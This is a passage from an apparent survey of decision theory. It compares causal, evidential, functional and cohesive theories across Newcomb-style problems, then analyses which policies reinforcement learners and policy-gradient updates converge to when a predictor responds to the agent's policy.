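Most predictors are less accurate than a perfect copy. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can still support the *ex ante* optimal policy if the agent treats such a predictor as though it ran simulations. For example, their 75% accurate predictor behaves as if it first tossed a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. It is therefore right half the time on heads and always on tails.

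A halfer gives probability 1/2 to tails and 1/4 to being the copy. A thirder counts three equally frequent positions (the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the copy after tails) and so gives probability 1/3 to being the copy. Both probabilities of being the copy are far above 1/1,001, so CDT recommends one-boxing.

The difference affects the choice when the prizes are closer in size. One-boxing has the higher J whenever M is more than twice K. CDT with thirding one-boxes under the same condition, but CDT with halfing one-boxes only when M is more than three times K. If M were two and a half times K, a CDT halfer would two-box even though one-boxing has the higher J.

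Some predictors respond to the agent's policy in a more complicated way. In Cooper and colleagues' main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each choose whether to testify against the other. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea receives 2 if she testifies, plus 3 if Theodora cooperates. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, Theodora does so each time with probability

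F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times at each waking, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Theodora wakes twice, which makes six copies, so a thirder in Dorothea's place assigns probability 6/7 to being a copy. Dorothea's *ex ante* return is J(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². It is highest at p ≈ 0.88, and CDT with thirding allows this policy.

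A finite number of simulations can reproduce only certain polynomials. In a second version, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora stays silent at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of simulations can reproduce this square root. But CDT depends only on how J changes when the policy changes slightly, so the simulations need only match the predictor's response near the policy the agent expects to follow.

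Cooper and colleagues prove that such a local match exists exactly when the response is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the policy. They also define a way of assigning beliefs, Generalised Generalised Thirding, that does not require explicit simulations. The agent weights each moment by how often it occurs and by how strongly the behaviour at that moment responds to a small change in the agent's policy.

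In the drug example, Dorothea can give probability 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being at one of Theodora's wakings. Silence loses her 2 in the first case and gains her 0.6 on average in the second, so it is better by 1/6 in expectation. This agrees with J(p) = 2.1 + 0.8p, which is highest when she always stays silent.

For an agent with beliefs of this kind, a policy is ratifiable under CDT if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise J at first order. Every *ex ante* optimal policy meets this condition, since otherwise a small shift would improve it.

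If the predictor's response is continuous but not smooth, simulation models can approximate it as closely as desired. Cooper and colleagues show that one can choose a policy for each model that CDT with thirding allows, so that these policies approach the set of *ex ante* optimal ones as the approximation improves. Their results also assume that the agent and the predictor randomize independently, so they don't cover a predictor that foresees the outcome of the agent's draw.

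### A predictor that no such belief can handle

Cooper and colleagues also prove that the method can fail when the predictor's response changes discontinuously with the agent's policy. In one example, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent will drink with any positive probability. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0. The unique best policy is never to drink, because its expected return J is 0, while drinking with any positive probability p gives J = −100p.

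Suppose a CDT agent expects to follow that policy. The wine is then safe. If the agent is the real one, it gains 1 by drinking. If it is instead part of the demon's prediction, its act makes no difference, because it expects the real agent to leave the wine alone, poisoned or not. The agent therefore prefers to drink as long as it gives some probability to being the real one, so the best policy is not ratifiable.

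The proof covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, the agent must give positive probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and regard its own act as making it more likely that the copy does the same. Second, it must give no probability to situations that cannot arise under its policy. An EDT agent unsure of its own policy would abstain, since drinking would prove that its probability of drinking was positive and therefore that the wine was poisoned.

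If the demon instead ran the agent 1,000 times and poisoned the wine when any copy drank, the probability of poisoning would vary continuously with the agent's probability of drinking. The best policy would then be to drink with a probability of about 1 in 200,000, and CDT with thirding would allow that policy.

### Other policies that pass

CDT with suitable beliefs may allow other policies as well as the best one. For example, three policies are ratifiable in the first version of the twins' problem.

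| Dorothea's probability of staying silent | J |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The middle policy is the worst one available. J is flat there, as it is at the maximum, so a small change in either direction makes no difference to J to first order. At zero, all of Theodora's simulations testify, so changing one simulation's choice cannot change the majority. A CDT agent that expects to testify therefore has no reason to choose otherwise.

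A related weakness is that an approximation can stay close to the predictor's response while adding small ripples, which create new flat points. Cooper and colleagues show that in a simple problem one can place the ripples so that any policy is the limit of policies that CDT allows. The *ex ante* optimal policies, by contrast, are limits of this kind under every sequence of approximations.

EDT with halfing avoids some of these failures. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent chooses among L, C and R, possibly twice without knowing it, and sometimes later between X and Y. Its *ex ante* return is

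J = 5 · P(L) · P(R) · P(X) + P(R) · P(Y)

A policy of always choosing C and X returns 0. CDT allows it because changing a single choice never produces the L and R needed for the prize of 5. An EDT agent changes both choices together, so it would switch to an even mix of L and R, which returns 1.25. But EDT allows always choosing R and Y, which returns only 1. Moving to the better policy requires changing the responses to two different observations, and an EDT agent compares responses to one observation at a time.

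## Whether the best policy or the best act should win

EDT and J(π) each give the right answer by their own definition, so a conflict between them doesn't by itself show that either is wrong. Calling an EDT agent mistaken for taking both transparent boxes, or for paying the XOR blackmailer, requires a reason to prefer J(π). The usual reason is that agents with the *ex ante* optimal policy end up richer.

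### The argument from riches

Defenders of EDT have long used this argument against CDT. Philosophers call it "Why ain'cha rich?", after a taunt that one-boxers aimed at two-boxers. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) considers a version from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that everyone can see in advance that one-boxing has the higher average return, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

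When both boxes are transparent, the same reasoning counts against EDT, since everyone can see in advance that agents who follow the best policy will end up far richer than EDT agents. Greene concludes that the wealth of EDT agents in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate EDT, because their success does not carry over to the transparent version.

An evidentialist can reply that we should compare returns only among people with the same evidence. People facing an opaque box all have the same evidence, and the one-boxers among them do better. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one. Greene describes an experiment that fits this reply, where the experimenter holds fixed only the facts that the act gives no evidence about. The position is consistent, but before looking into the boxes, an EDT agent would pay a lot to avoid acting on it.

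### What an EDT agent would pay in advance

Suppose the predictor is almost never wrong and foresees whether the agent will wear a blindfold. A blindfolded EDT agent takes only the second box and averages almost $1,000,000. Without the blindfold it takes both boxes and averages about $1,000, so it would pay up to $999,000 for the blindfold. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, it would pay up to $979,000. At that error rate, a binding promise to take only the second box if it sees the million would be worth $10 more than the blindfold, because the agent could still take the thousand whenever it saw that the second box was empty.

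In XOR blackmail, before any letter arrived, the homeowner would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. She would pay the same amount to have her mail destroyed unread.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses Brian Skyrms's term "self-recommending" for a theory that ranks its own followers' behaviour among the best available. EDT fails this test when the boxes are transparent. Meacham accepts that a sound theory can fail it when the agent expects to forget something, to change its goals or to fail to follow the theory. But an EDT agent about to look into the boxes expects to know more afterwards, to want the same money and to follow EDT exactly.

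Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne blame results of this kind on the agent's inability to bind herself, not on the decision theory she follows. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve in turn. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so she accepts every piece and ends with −9. She would avoid this if she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces.

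Under what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Transparent Newcomb therefore does not count against EDT, because an EDT agent would bind itself if it could. Newcomb's problem would still count against CDT, because a CDT agent would have no reason to bind itself to one-boxing if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born.

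However, Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that an agent that can bind itself has more options and so faces a different problem, and that good advice in that problem does not make up for bad advice in the original. He compares the ability to bind oneself to giving the man in Damascus a coin whose flips Death cannot foresee. The coin would help him, as omniscience would, but he has neither. An agent's inability to bind itself would excuse a theory's bad result only if every theory gave that result without binding, and Meacham constructs one that does not.

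### Theories that act as if bound

Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent acts as it would have bound itself to act at the outset. It chooses the strategy S with the highest value of

CoEU(S) = Σ_w ic(w : S) · u(w)

Here w is a complete course of events, u(w) is its value to the agent at the outset, and S gives an act for every decision problem the agent might face. ic(w : S) is the agent's initial probability for w on the supposition that the agent follows S. This supposition can be evidential or causal. If it is evidential, the formula is J computed from the agent's initial beliefs.

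People often ask Meacham why an agent should act on its initial beliefs when it now knows more. He replies that the strategy already takes new knowledge into account, since it can prescribe different acts for different states of belief. He also thinks it begs the question to assume that a reasonable act must maximize expected value given the agent's current beliefs.

The choice of initial beliefs still matters. Meacham prefers to use the beliefs an agent ought to have with no evidence, rather than those it happens to start with. An EDT agent that came into existence already knowing what was in the boxes would never have expected one-boxing to make it rich, so he holds that the argument from riches would not apply to it.

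He admits that cohesive decision theory has odd results of its own. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes she will probably drink if she goes. She should presumably stay at home, but the theory tells her to go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

*Functional Decision Theory* presents a theory (FDT) that treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and recommends the output that would give the best outcome. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had outlined a similar theory earlier. Isaacs and Levinstein describe FDT as CDT with two changes. It holds fixed whatever does not depend on the agent's decision procedure, rather than whatever does not depend on the act. It also counts some non-causal dependence, such as that between two runs of the same program.

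The updateless EDT described by MacDermott and colleagues matches the evidential version of cohesive decision theory if both start from the same beliefs. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, CDT also has an updateless version, and both updateless CDT and updateless EDT one-box in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Their recommendations differ in some other problems.

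| Theory | What it compares | Newcomb's problem | A gene that causes illness and a policy of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless EDT, or cohesive theory read evidentially | Returns of agents that have each policy | One-box | Abstain |
| Cohesive theory read causally | Effects of adopting each policy | Depends on the starting point | Smoke |
| FDT | Returns if the decision procedure had each output | One-box | Smoke |

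The uncertain entry comes from Greene. Adopting a one-boxing policy helps only if the forecast has not yet been made, so an agent with no evidence must consider the probability that it is located before the forecast. With the usual prizes and a nearly perfect predictor, it one-boxes if that probability is above 0.001. Greene doubts that such an agent could have a definite probability for this. He thinks a good theory should one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the medical problem, and suggests that FDT might do both.

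However, FDT has a gap in its foundations. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that FDT depends on what would happen if a mathematical function had an output that it does not in fact have, but does not specify how to compute the probabilities. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, so FDT cannot use the standard rules. Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act. That supposition is close to conditioning on a policy, as J does on its evidential reading, and it is possible because some agents do have the policy.

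### Leaving money in plain sight

An agent with the best policy for transparent Newcomb sees $1,001,000 and leaves $1,000 of it behind. Schwarz calls FDT's recommendations in such cases "insane". In his main example, a blackmailer will ruin someone by revealing a secret unless the victim pays $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never be in such a position again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz answers that this victim has already received one and so can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

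J agrees with FDT here only if the blackmailer is very accurate indeed. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer threatens exactly those people it expects to pay, with an error rate of ε. The two policies then return

J(pay) = −(1 − ε) × $1

J(refuse) = −ε × $1,000,000

Refusing is better only if the predictor's error rate ε is below about one in a million. At an error rate of 1%, refusers lose $10,000 on average and payers lose 99 cents, so the *ex ante* optimal policy is to pay. The example is therefore less damaging to J than it first appears, although Schwarz can still use it against J if the predictor is accurate enough.

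Schwarz also disputes that agents who follow FDT are richer in any neutral sense. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, and among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes do better. FDT's followers do better only if we also count which situations they get into. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for success over its whole lifetime should count this. To test rationality, he prefers to compare results across many decision problems regardless of how the agent came to face them, but he concedes that he cannot prove this test is better.

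In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT tells him to have children, because if it advised against having children, he would probably not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents lead much worse lives than CDT agents in this situation. A defender of FDT can object that the comparison includes only people who were born.

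Greene defends what he calls success-first theories, which judge a decision theory by how well its followers do. He requires the comparison to use fair problems, in which rewards may depend on what the agent would choose but not on which theory leads it to choose that way. If a demon kills every follower of CDT, their deaths are not evidence about CDT's merits, just as a trial in which someone poisons every patient who takes a flu drug does not show that the drug is ineffective. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards one-boxing whatever the reason for it. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair problem.

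Schwarz tests the idea with a demon that gives the million to agents disposed to two-box, whereas the usual Newcomb demon gives it to agents disposed to one-box. An agent disposed to respond differently to each demon can get the million from both. If the agent must have the same disposition toward both, the better disposition depends on which demon the agent is more likely to meet.

### Were the opportunities equal?

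Getting richer is poor evidence of good judgement if some people had better opportunities than others. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which followers of CDT choose from a five-star menu and followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells (2019) imagines an observer who fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed man takes only the opaque box each month and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed man takes both boxes and nearly always gets $1,000. The blue-eyed man is richer, yet he wastes $1,000 every month by leaving the other box. Wells says the same about Newcomb's problem if the predictor works from a brain scan, since one-boxers tend to have the brain property that leads the predictor to put in the million.

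Ahmed answers with Frankfurt cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In these cases, a hidden controller would force a person to act in a certain way if the person were about to do otherwise, but never intervenes because the person acts that way unprompted. Many philosophers hold that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this cannot also excuse two-boxers by saying that they never had an opportunity to win the million.

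A short calculation shows how much the demand for equal opportunity assumes. Let K stand for the circumstances, which Wells defines as the facts about how outcomes causally depend on the agent's act. People who choose a have an average return of

Σ_K P(K | a) · u(a, K)

This is the EDT score. If people who choose different acts face the same mix of circumstances, P(K | a) equals P(K), and the sum is also the CDT score. In a single decision with no earlier observation, a comparison that meets Wells's condition can therefore never favour EDT over CDT. An evidentialist can fairly object that the condition assumes the causal answer.

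Wells's own case against EDT has two stages. A fair coin flip determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. A predictor has forecast which the agent will do and set a light accordingly. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast was "free", and off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast was "buy". In the other two cases, a second coin flip determines whether the light is on. The agent must look at the light unless it pays $2,000 not to. With a perfect predictor, the EDT scores are as follows.

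| What the agent sees | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent foresees that if it looked, it would buy the box whatever the light showed, so it pays the $2,000, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks and takes the box for free, as the *ex ante* optimal policy requires, and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both agents the same chances, so Wells concludes that EDT agents are poorer because they choose badly. He also rejects the excuse that EDT agents cannot bind themselves, because CDT agents can't either.

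In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) replies that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which EDT agents do worse. As Weatherson explains the objection, the two agents have different beliefs about what they will do at the second stage. A CDT agent that expected to switch to EDT before then would also pay the fee. Ahmed also says he has a case in which CDT agents do worse despite equal opportunities. Weatherson answers that if differing beliefs invalidate Wells's comparison, they also invalidate the comparison in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one.

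Arntzenius had earlier tried to show the same weakness with baseball. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. Whichever it is told, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better to an EDT agent, which therefore loses about $7 over ten games. A CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains about $7. Ahmed and Price (2012) object in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* that the example is subtly incoherent.

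Weatherson offers a game that avoids the dispute over beliefs. The agent sees a fair coin and says "up" or "down", and a demon that has predicted its strategy then guesses the coin. If the agent says "up" on both heads and tails, the demon learns nothing and guesses at random. The agent then averages 220 on heads and 34 on tails. If it says "down" only on tails, its answer reveals the coin, and it receives 40 on heads and 44 on tails. After seeing tails, an EDT agent says "down" because it prefers 44 to 34. It therefore averages 42 over the whole game, whereas always saying "up" would average 127.

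The local effect of saying "down" after tails is a gain of 5, and the remote effect is a loss of 90. Every agent says "up" after heads, so different beliefs about that response cannot explain the loss. Agents who follow some versions of CDT also say "down" after tails and incur the same loss. Lowering the largest prize on heads from 400 to below 60 would make the EDT agent richer than the others, even though the EDT agent's choice after tails does not depend on that prize. Weatherson concludes that EDT's defenders cannot consistently use the argument from riches. He leaves open whether defenders of theories such as FDT can. They have a stronger case for using it, because their theories take the prize on heads into account after tails.

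### When avoiding information is reasonable

Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem was the wrong basis for Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news. FDT and cohesive decision theory also recommend one-boxing, but not because it is good news. Isaacs and Levinstein also see some sense in paying for a blindfold, since it prevents a later choice that the agent already regards as worse.

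John's payment to rig the red light has no such purpose, because he has no later decision to protect. Isaacs and Levinstein compare it to paying extra to a company that warns people the day before a migraine, so that it sends some false warnings too. Each warning becomes less alarming, but the customer has just as many migraines. Even someone who follows EDT would not buy the false warnings in advance. But for a customer who has just received a warning, learning that they had paid for false ones would be good news.

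Evidentialists have a good reply to the first version of John's story, in which the two red lights look the same. Under halfing, his probability of torture after seeing red is 0.495/0.59, or about 84%, whether or not he pays, so he keeps his dollar. This reply fails when one light is bright and the other dim. Evidentialists can still point out that torture follows a smaller share of red lights for payers than for refusers, but this is because payers rig extra red lights. Payers are tortured just as often as refusers, so the smaller share gives John no reason to want to be a payer.

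XOR blackmail has the same feature, since termites are equally common among payers and refusers. An evidentialist may be able to defend EDT by objecting to unequal opportunities when the boxes are transparent, but not in XOR blackmail. There, the evidentialist has to argue for counting only people who have read the letter.

### What an engineer could build instead

Schwarz points out that an engineer can get many of the benefits of FDT by changing what an agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who foresee this will leave it alone. Two clones who care about each other's prison sentences will both stay silent under questioning.

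The same method works for EDT agents, but the change required can be far larger. With transparent boxes, an agent will leave the $1,000 behind if its dislike of taking both boxes is worth slightly more than $1,000. In XOR blackmail with a nearly perfect predictor, the dislike of paying must be worth about $999,000 to stop an EDT agent from paying. An agent that disliked paying blackmailers that much would also refuse to pay a $1,000 ransom for files worth $900,000, even if paying were certain to bring them back.

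## What learning by trial and error settles on

Most AI systems get their behaviour from training, and few act on a decision theory that someone wrote into them. Reinforcement learning aims for the highest expected return, J(π), using a rule that changes the policy based on past runs. When a predictor responds to the policy, a rule that works well in chess can miss the best policy, and can even lower the return at every step.

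### Repeating what has paid well

The simplest way to learn by trial and error is to record what followed each act and repeat whichever act has worked best. This is usually called the law of effect. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) proves that an agent that learns this way comes to follow EDT. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial but thinks the result is worth stating because people often find it surprising.

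Suppose the agent observes o and then takes act a in many runs. As the number of runs grows, its average return over those runs approaches E[R | o, a], which is the EDT score. An agent that picks the act with the highest average therefore picks the act that EDT recommends.

This works only if the same act after the same observation has the same chance of each return throughout training. The agent must also keep trying every act after every observation, and must eventually choose the one with the highest average return. The first condition fails if the environment responds to the agent's policy while the policy is still changing.

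The record must also be the agent's own. In the smoking example, an agent that learned from other people's histories would see that smokers do much worse, so it would abstain. Suppose instead that it learns from its own trials. In each trial it tosses a coin to decide whether to smoke, and it has an independent 20% chance of carrying the gene. The gene does not influence the coin, so smoking averages 10 more than abstaining, and the agent learns to smoke.

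If an agent in Newcomb's problem chooses by tossing a coin, and the predictor can foresee how the coin will land, the choice is still correlated with the prediction. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If the predictor knows only that the agent is tossing a fair coin, the choice is independent of the prediction, and two-boxing averages $1,000 more than one-boxing.

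### Learners that must be content with their own policy

Bell and colleagues studied that second kind of environment, where returns depend on the agent's probabilities. Their agents are value-based, meaning that they estimate the return from each act in each state and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate. They also have to explore. An ε-greedy agent takes the act with the highest estimate except for a small share ε of the time, when it tries another. A softmax agent gives every act some probability, with more for higher estimates, and a "temperature" sets how even the probabilities are. Both usually explore less as training goes on.

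Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy. They assume that the agent ends up choosing the acts with the highest estimates, and that the estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to. If it kept taking an act with a lower expected return than another, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference and it would change its policy.

In a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, so it is the only one the agent can converge to. That policy returns 5, while always one-boxing would return 10.

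The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, the first of two acts always gives a reward 1 higher than the second, but both rewards are reduced by 100(p − ½)², where p is the agent's probability of taking the first act. The best policy has p = 0.505 and an expected return of about 0.50. An agent that converges must end up always taking the first act, for a return of −24.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment's response varies continuously with the policy, but there may be more than one. Bell and colleagues give a coordination game in which the opponent samples its action from the agent's own policy. Both get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Choosing A has the higher expected reward only if the agent already chooses it more than a third of the time. An agent that starts below a third will tend to settle on B, although always choosing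 A would give twice the reward.

An agent that stops exploring can also settle on one-boxing. Its estimates then need to be accurate only for the acts it keeps taking, and Bell and colleagues prove that in this case those acts need only be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition. For example, an agent might one-box a few times, do well and never try two-boxing again.

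These results are compatible with Oesterheld's. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent has no randomness hidden from it, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Value-based learning then leads to one-boxing, as the law of effect does. Against a policy-sampling predictor, the estimates approach E[R | a, π], the EDT score for an agent that knows its own policy. EDT recommends two-boxing there, as in the case of the agent with a known p, because the act gives such an agent no evidence about the forecast. The agent follows the evidence in both cases.

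### The three problems

Suppose an agent keeps a separate average return for each act after each observation, explores less and less often, and settles on a policy. Suppose also that the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, whether it foresees the agent's act or draws its own sample from the agent's probabilities.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to one-box against an act-matching predictor, because one-boxing earns an average of $990,000 and two-boxing earns $11,000. It settles on two-boxing against a policy-sampling predictor.

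In transparent Newcomb, when the box is full, the agent's average payoff is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing. These averages are the same for both predictors, so the agent learns to two-box with either. As it does, it sees a full box less and less often, but this doesn't lower the averages, because they include only runs in which the box was full.

In XOR blackmail with an act-matching predictor, an agent that receives a letter loses on average about $1,100 if it pays and $500,000 if it refuses, so it learns to pay. With a policy-sampling predictor, refusing is better by $1,000, as it was for the homeowner who knew her own probability of paying, so the agent can settle only on refusing.

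Another kind of learner tries a whole policy for many runs, records the average return over all of them, then does the same for the next policy. The table gives each learner's eventual choice and its average return, excluding the few runs spent exploring.

| What the learner averages | Predictor | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, full box | XOR blackmail, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return for each observation and act | Act-matching | One-box, $990,000 | Two-box, $11,000 | Pay, −$10,980 |
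| Return for each observation and act | Policy-sampling | Two-box, $11,000 | Two-box, $11,000 | Refuse, −$10,000 |
| Return for each whole policy | Either | One-box, $990,000 | One-box, $990,010 | Refuse, −$10,000 |

The rows match the answers of EDT, CDT and the *ex ante* optimal policy, in that order. So the same learning rule can look evidential or causal, depending on whether the predictor foresees the agent's random draws.

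Comparing whole policies can be slow. In XOR blackmail, refusing is better by an average of $980 a run, but the 1% chance of a million-dollar loss gives returns a standard deviation of about $100,000. The agent would need about 82,000 runs of each policy before the difference in averages was twice its standard error, whereas in Newcomb's problem a handful of runs would be enough.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies without learning. It receives the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, calculates the return for each of a range of one-boxing probabilities, and picks the best. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, with prizes of 10 and 1 and a predictor that reads the policy, the agent one-boxed above the threshold accuracy of 0.55 and two-boxed below it. This confirms that the calculation picks the *ex ante* optimal policy, but an agent that had to learn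 the predictor's behaviour would face a harder task.

### When the predictor never errs

In transparent Newcomb with a perfect act-matching predictor, the outcome depends on the agent's starting estimates. The agent can never take both boxes after seeing a full one, so it never collects data on that choice.

Suppose the agent's estimate for the missing case, two-boxing on a full box, starts at zero. The agent one-boxes on a full box, receives $1,000,000, which is the *ex ante* optimal return, and has no reason to change. Designers sometimes start all estimates high instead, to encourage an agent to try everything. If the missing estimate starts at $2,000,000, the agent intends to two-box, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. Occasionally exploration leads it to one-box on a full box and receive $1,000,000, but that is still less than the $2,000,000 it expects from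 two-boxing, and nothing ever corrects that estimate. If the predictor made even rare errors, the missing case would sometimes occur, and the agent would learn to two-box from either starting estimate.

### Learners that never settle

The second row of the table describes agents whose policies converge, but some agents' policies never do. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to stay or flee with equal probability. An ε-greedy agent always favours one act, so its policy cannot converge. It favours one city until that city's average reward falls below the other's, and then it switches.

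Over the whole run, the agent may go to each city about equally often, as it would under the best policy. But Death responds to the agent's current probabilities, which are very uneven at any moment. If the agent goes to its favoured city with 99% probability, its average return is about 0.2, compared with 5 under the best policy.

Softmax agents can mix evenly, and in experiments by Bell and colleagues they often reached the ratifiable policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. In the version of Death in Damascus where the best policy is to flee two thirds of the time, they converged reliably when cooled slowly. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-act problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mix, and a softmax agent drifts away from that policy whenever it comes close. They prove that the agent's policy almost surely never converges under a condition that slowly cooling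 softmax agents can meet.

Agents sometimes get a higher return by failing to converge. Bell and colleagues describe a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock draws every time and returns 0, but it is not ratifiable, because against an opponent that always plays rock the agent would do better with paper. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which returns −3, the lowest return of any policy. In their experiments, ε-greedy agents instead played mostly one move for a long stretch before switching to another. With ε at 1%, such an agent loses about 0.09 per round.

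An ε-greedy agent can also do well in Newcomb's problem without converging. Suppose the predictor knows which act the agent currently favours but not when it will explore. While the agent favours one-boxing, the opaque box always contains $1,000,000. Whenever the agent explores by two-boxing, it therefore gets $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than it gets by one-boxing.

After one such reward, the agent's average for two-boxing is higher than its average for one-boxing, so it switches. The predictor then leaves the box empty, the next two-boxing pays $1,000, the average drops to $501,000, and the agent goes back to one-boxing. The average for two-boxing rises above $1,000,000 again only after about a thousand more exploratory two-boxings that find the box full. An agent that starts out one-boxing therefore keeps one-boxing nearly all the time, although its policy never settles. If it starts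 out two-boxing, its exploratory one-boxing finds an empty box, so it keeps two-boxing and getting $1,000.

An agent that averages its whole record combines runs made under different policies. The box was empty when the agent two-boxed by choice, so two-boxing is evidence about the policy in force at the time, much as it is for an agent unsure of its own p. Something similar can happen with a policy-sampling predictor if exploration is rare. Bell and colleagues prove that if the proportion of the time an ε-greedy agent takes each act settles in the long run, all acts whose proportion stays above zero must yield the same reward when taken every time. In Newcomb's problem this rules out an even split but allows either act to take up nearly the whole record.

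### The missing part of the gradient

Many training methods, known as policy-gradient methods, adjust the probability of each act directly instead of estimating its value. Bell and colleagues leave them for later work, but the calculation for Newcomb's problem is short. After a run, the method makes the acts the agent took more likely if the return was high and less likely if it was low. On average, this changes p, the probability of one-boxing, in proportion to the difference between the two acts' returns under the current policy.

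With an accurate policy-sampling predictor, J(p) = pM + (1 − p)K, and its slope is

J′(p) = −K + M

The M term comes from the predictor filling the box more often. An ordinary policy-gradient update contains only the −K term, because it compares acts under one policy and leaves out the derivative of the predictor's response.

The update therefore lowers the agent's average return. An agent that starts at p = 0.9 initially averages $900,100. As training lowers p, its average return falls by $9,990 for each percentage point, until it two-boxes every time and averages $1,000.

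If the predictor foresees which act the agent will draw, the difference between the two acts' returns already includes the effect of the prediction. The update therefore has the full slope of M − K, and the agent learns to one-box.

The next table compares the slope of J with the part of that slope that an ordinary update uses, assuming a policy-sampling predictor that makes no errors. In XOR blackmail, x is the probability of paying and the chance of termites is 1%.

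| Problem | Slope of J | Part in the ordinary update |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | M − K | −K |
| Transparent Newcomb, response to a full box | M − 2pK | −pK |
| XOR blackmail, response to the letter | −K(0.01 + 1.96x) | −K(0.01 + 0.98x) |

In XOR blackmail, paying more often also brings more letters, so the part that the ordinary update leaves out has the same sign as the part it includes. The ordinary update is therefore too small, but it still leads to the right policy.

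*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note about the language model Kimi K2.6, explains how the same gap appears when copies of a language model play against each other. Two copies each choose to cooperate or defect. A copy that cooperates loses one point and gives the other copy two. If both cooperate with probability p, each averages p points, so J has a slope of +1 in p. But if the other copy's p is held fixed, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, so the ordinary update has a slope of −1.

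In the note's training method, the model answers the same prompt many times, and each answer's grade is its average score against the other answers. The update makes answers with above-average grades more likely. Suppose 12 of 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer gets a grade of 7/15, each defecting answer gets 24/15, and the group average is 0.75. The update therefore makes cooperation less likely, even though the average grade would be 1 if all the answers cooperated and 0 if they all defected. If all the answers make the same choice, every grade equals the average and the update changes nothing.

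In *performative* reinforcement learning, the environment changes in response to the deployed policy, and researchers have separate names for the two possible targets. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) calls a policy performatively optimal if it has the highest return once the environment has responded to it, which corresponds to the *ex ante* optimal policy. A policy is performatively stable if, in the environment it produces, no other policy would do better, which corresponds to being ratifiable.

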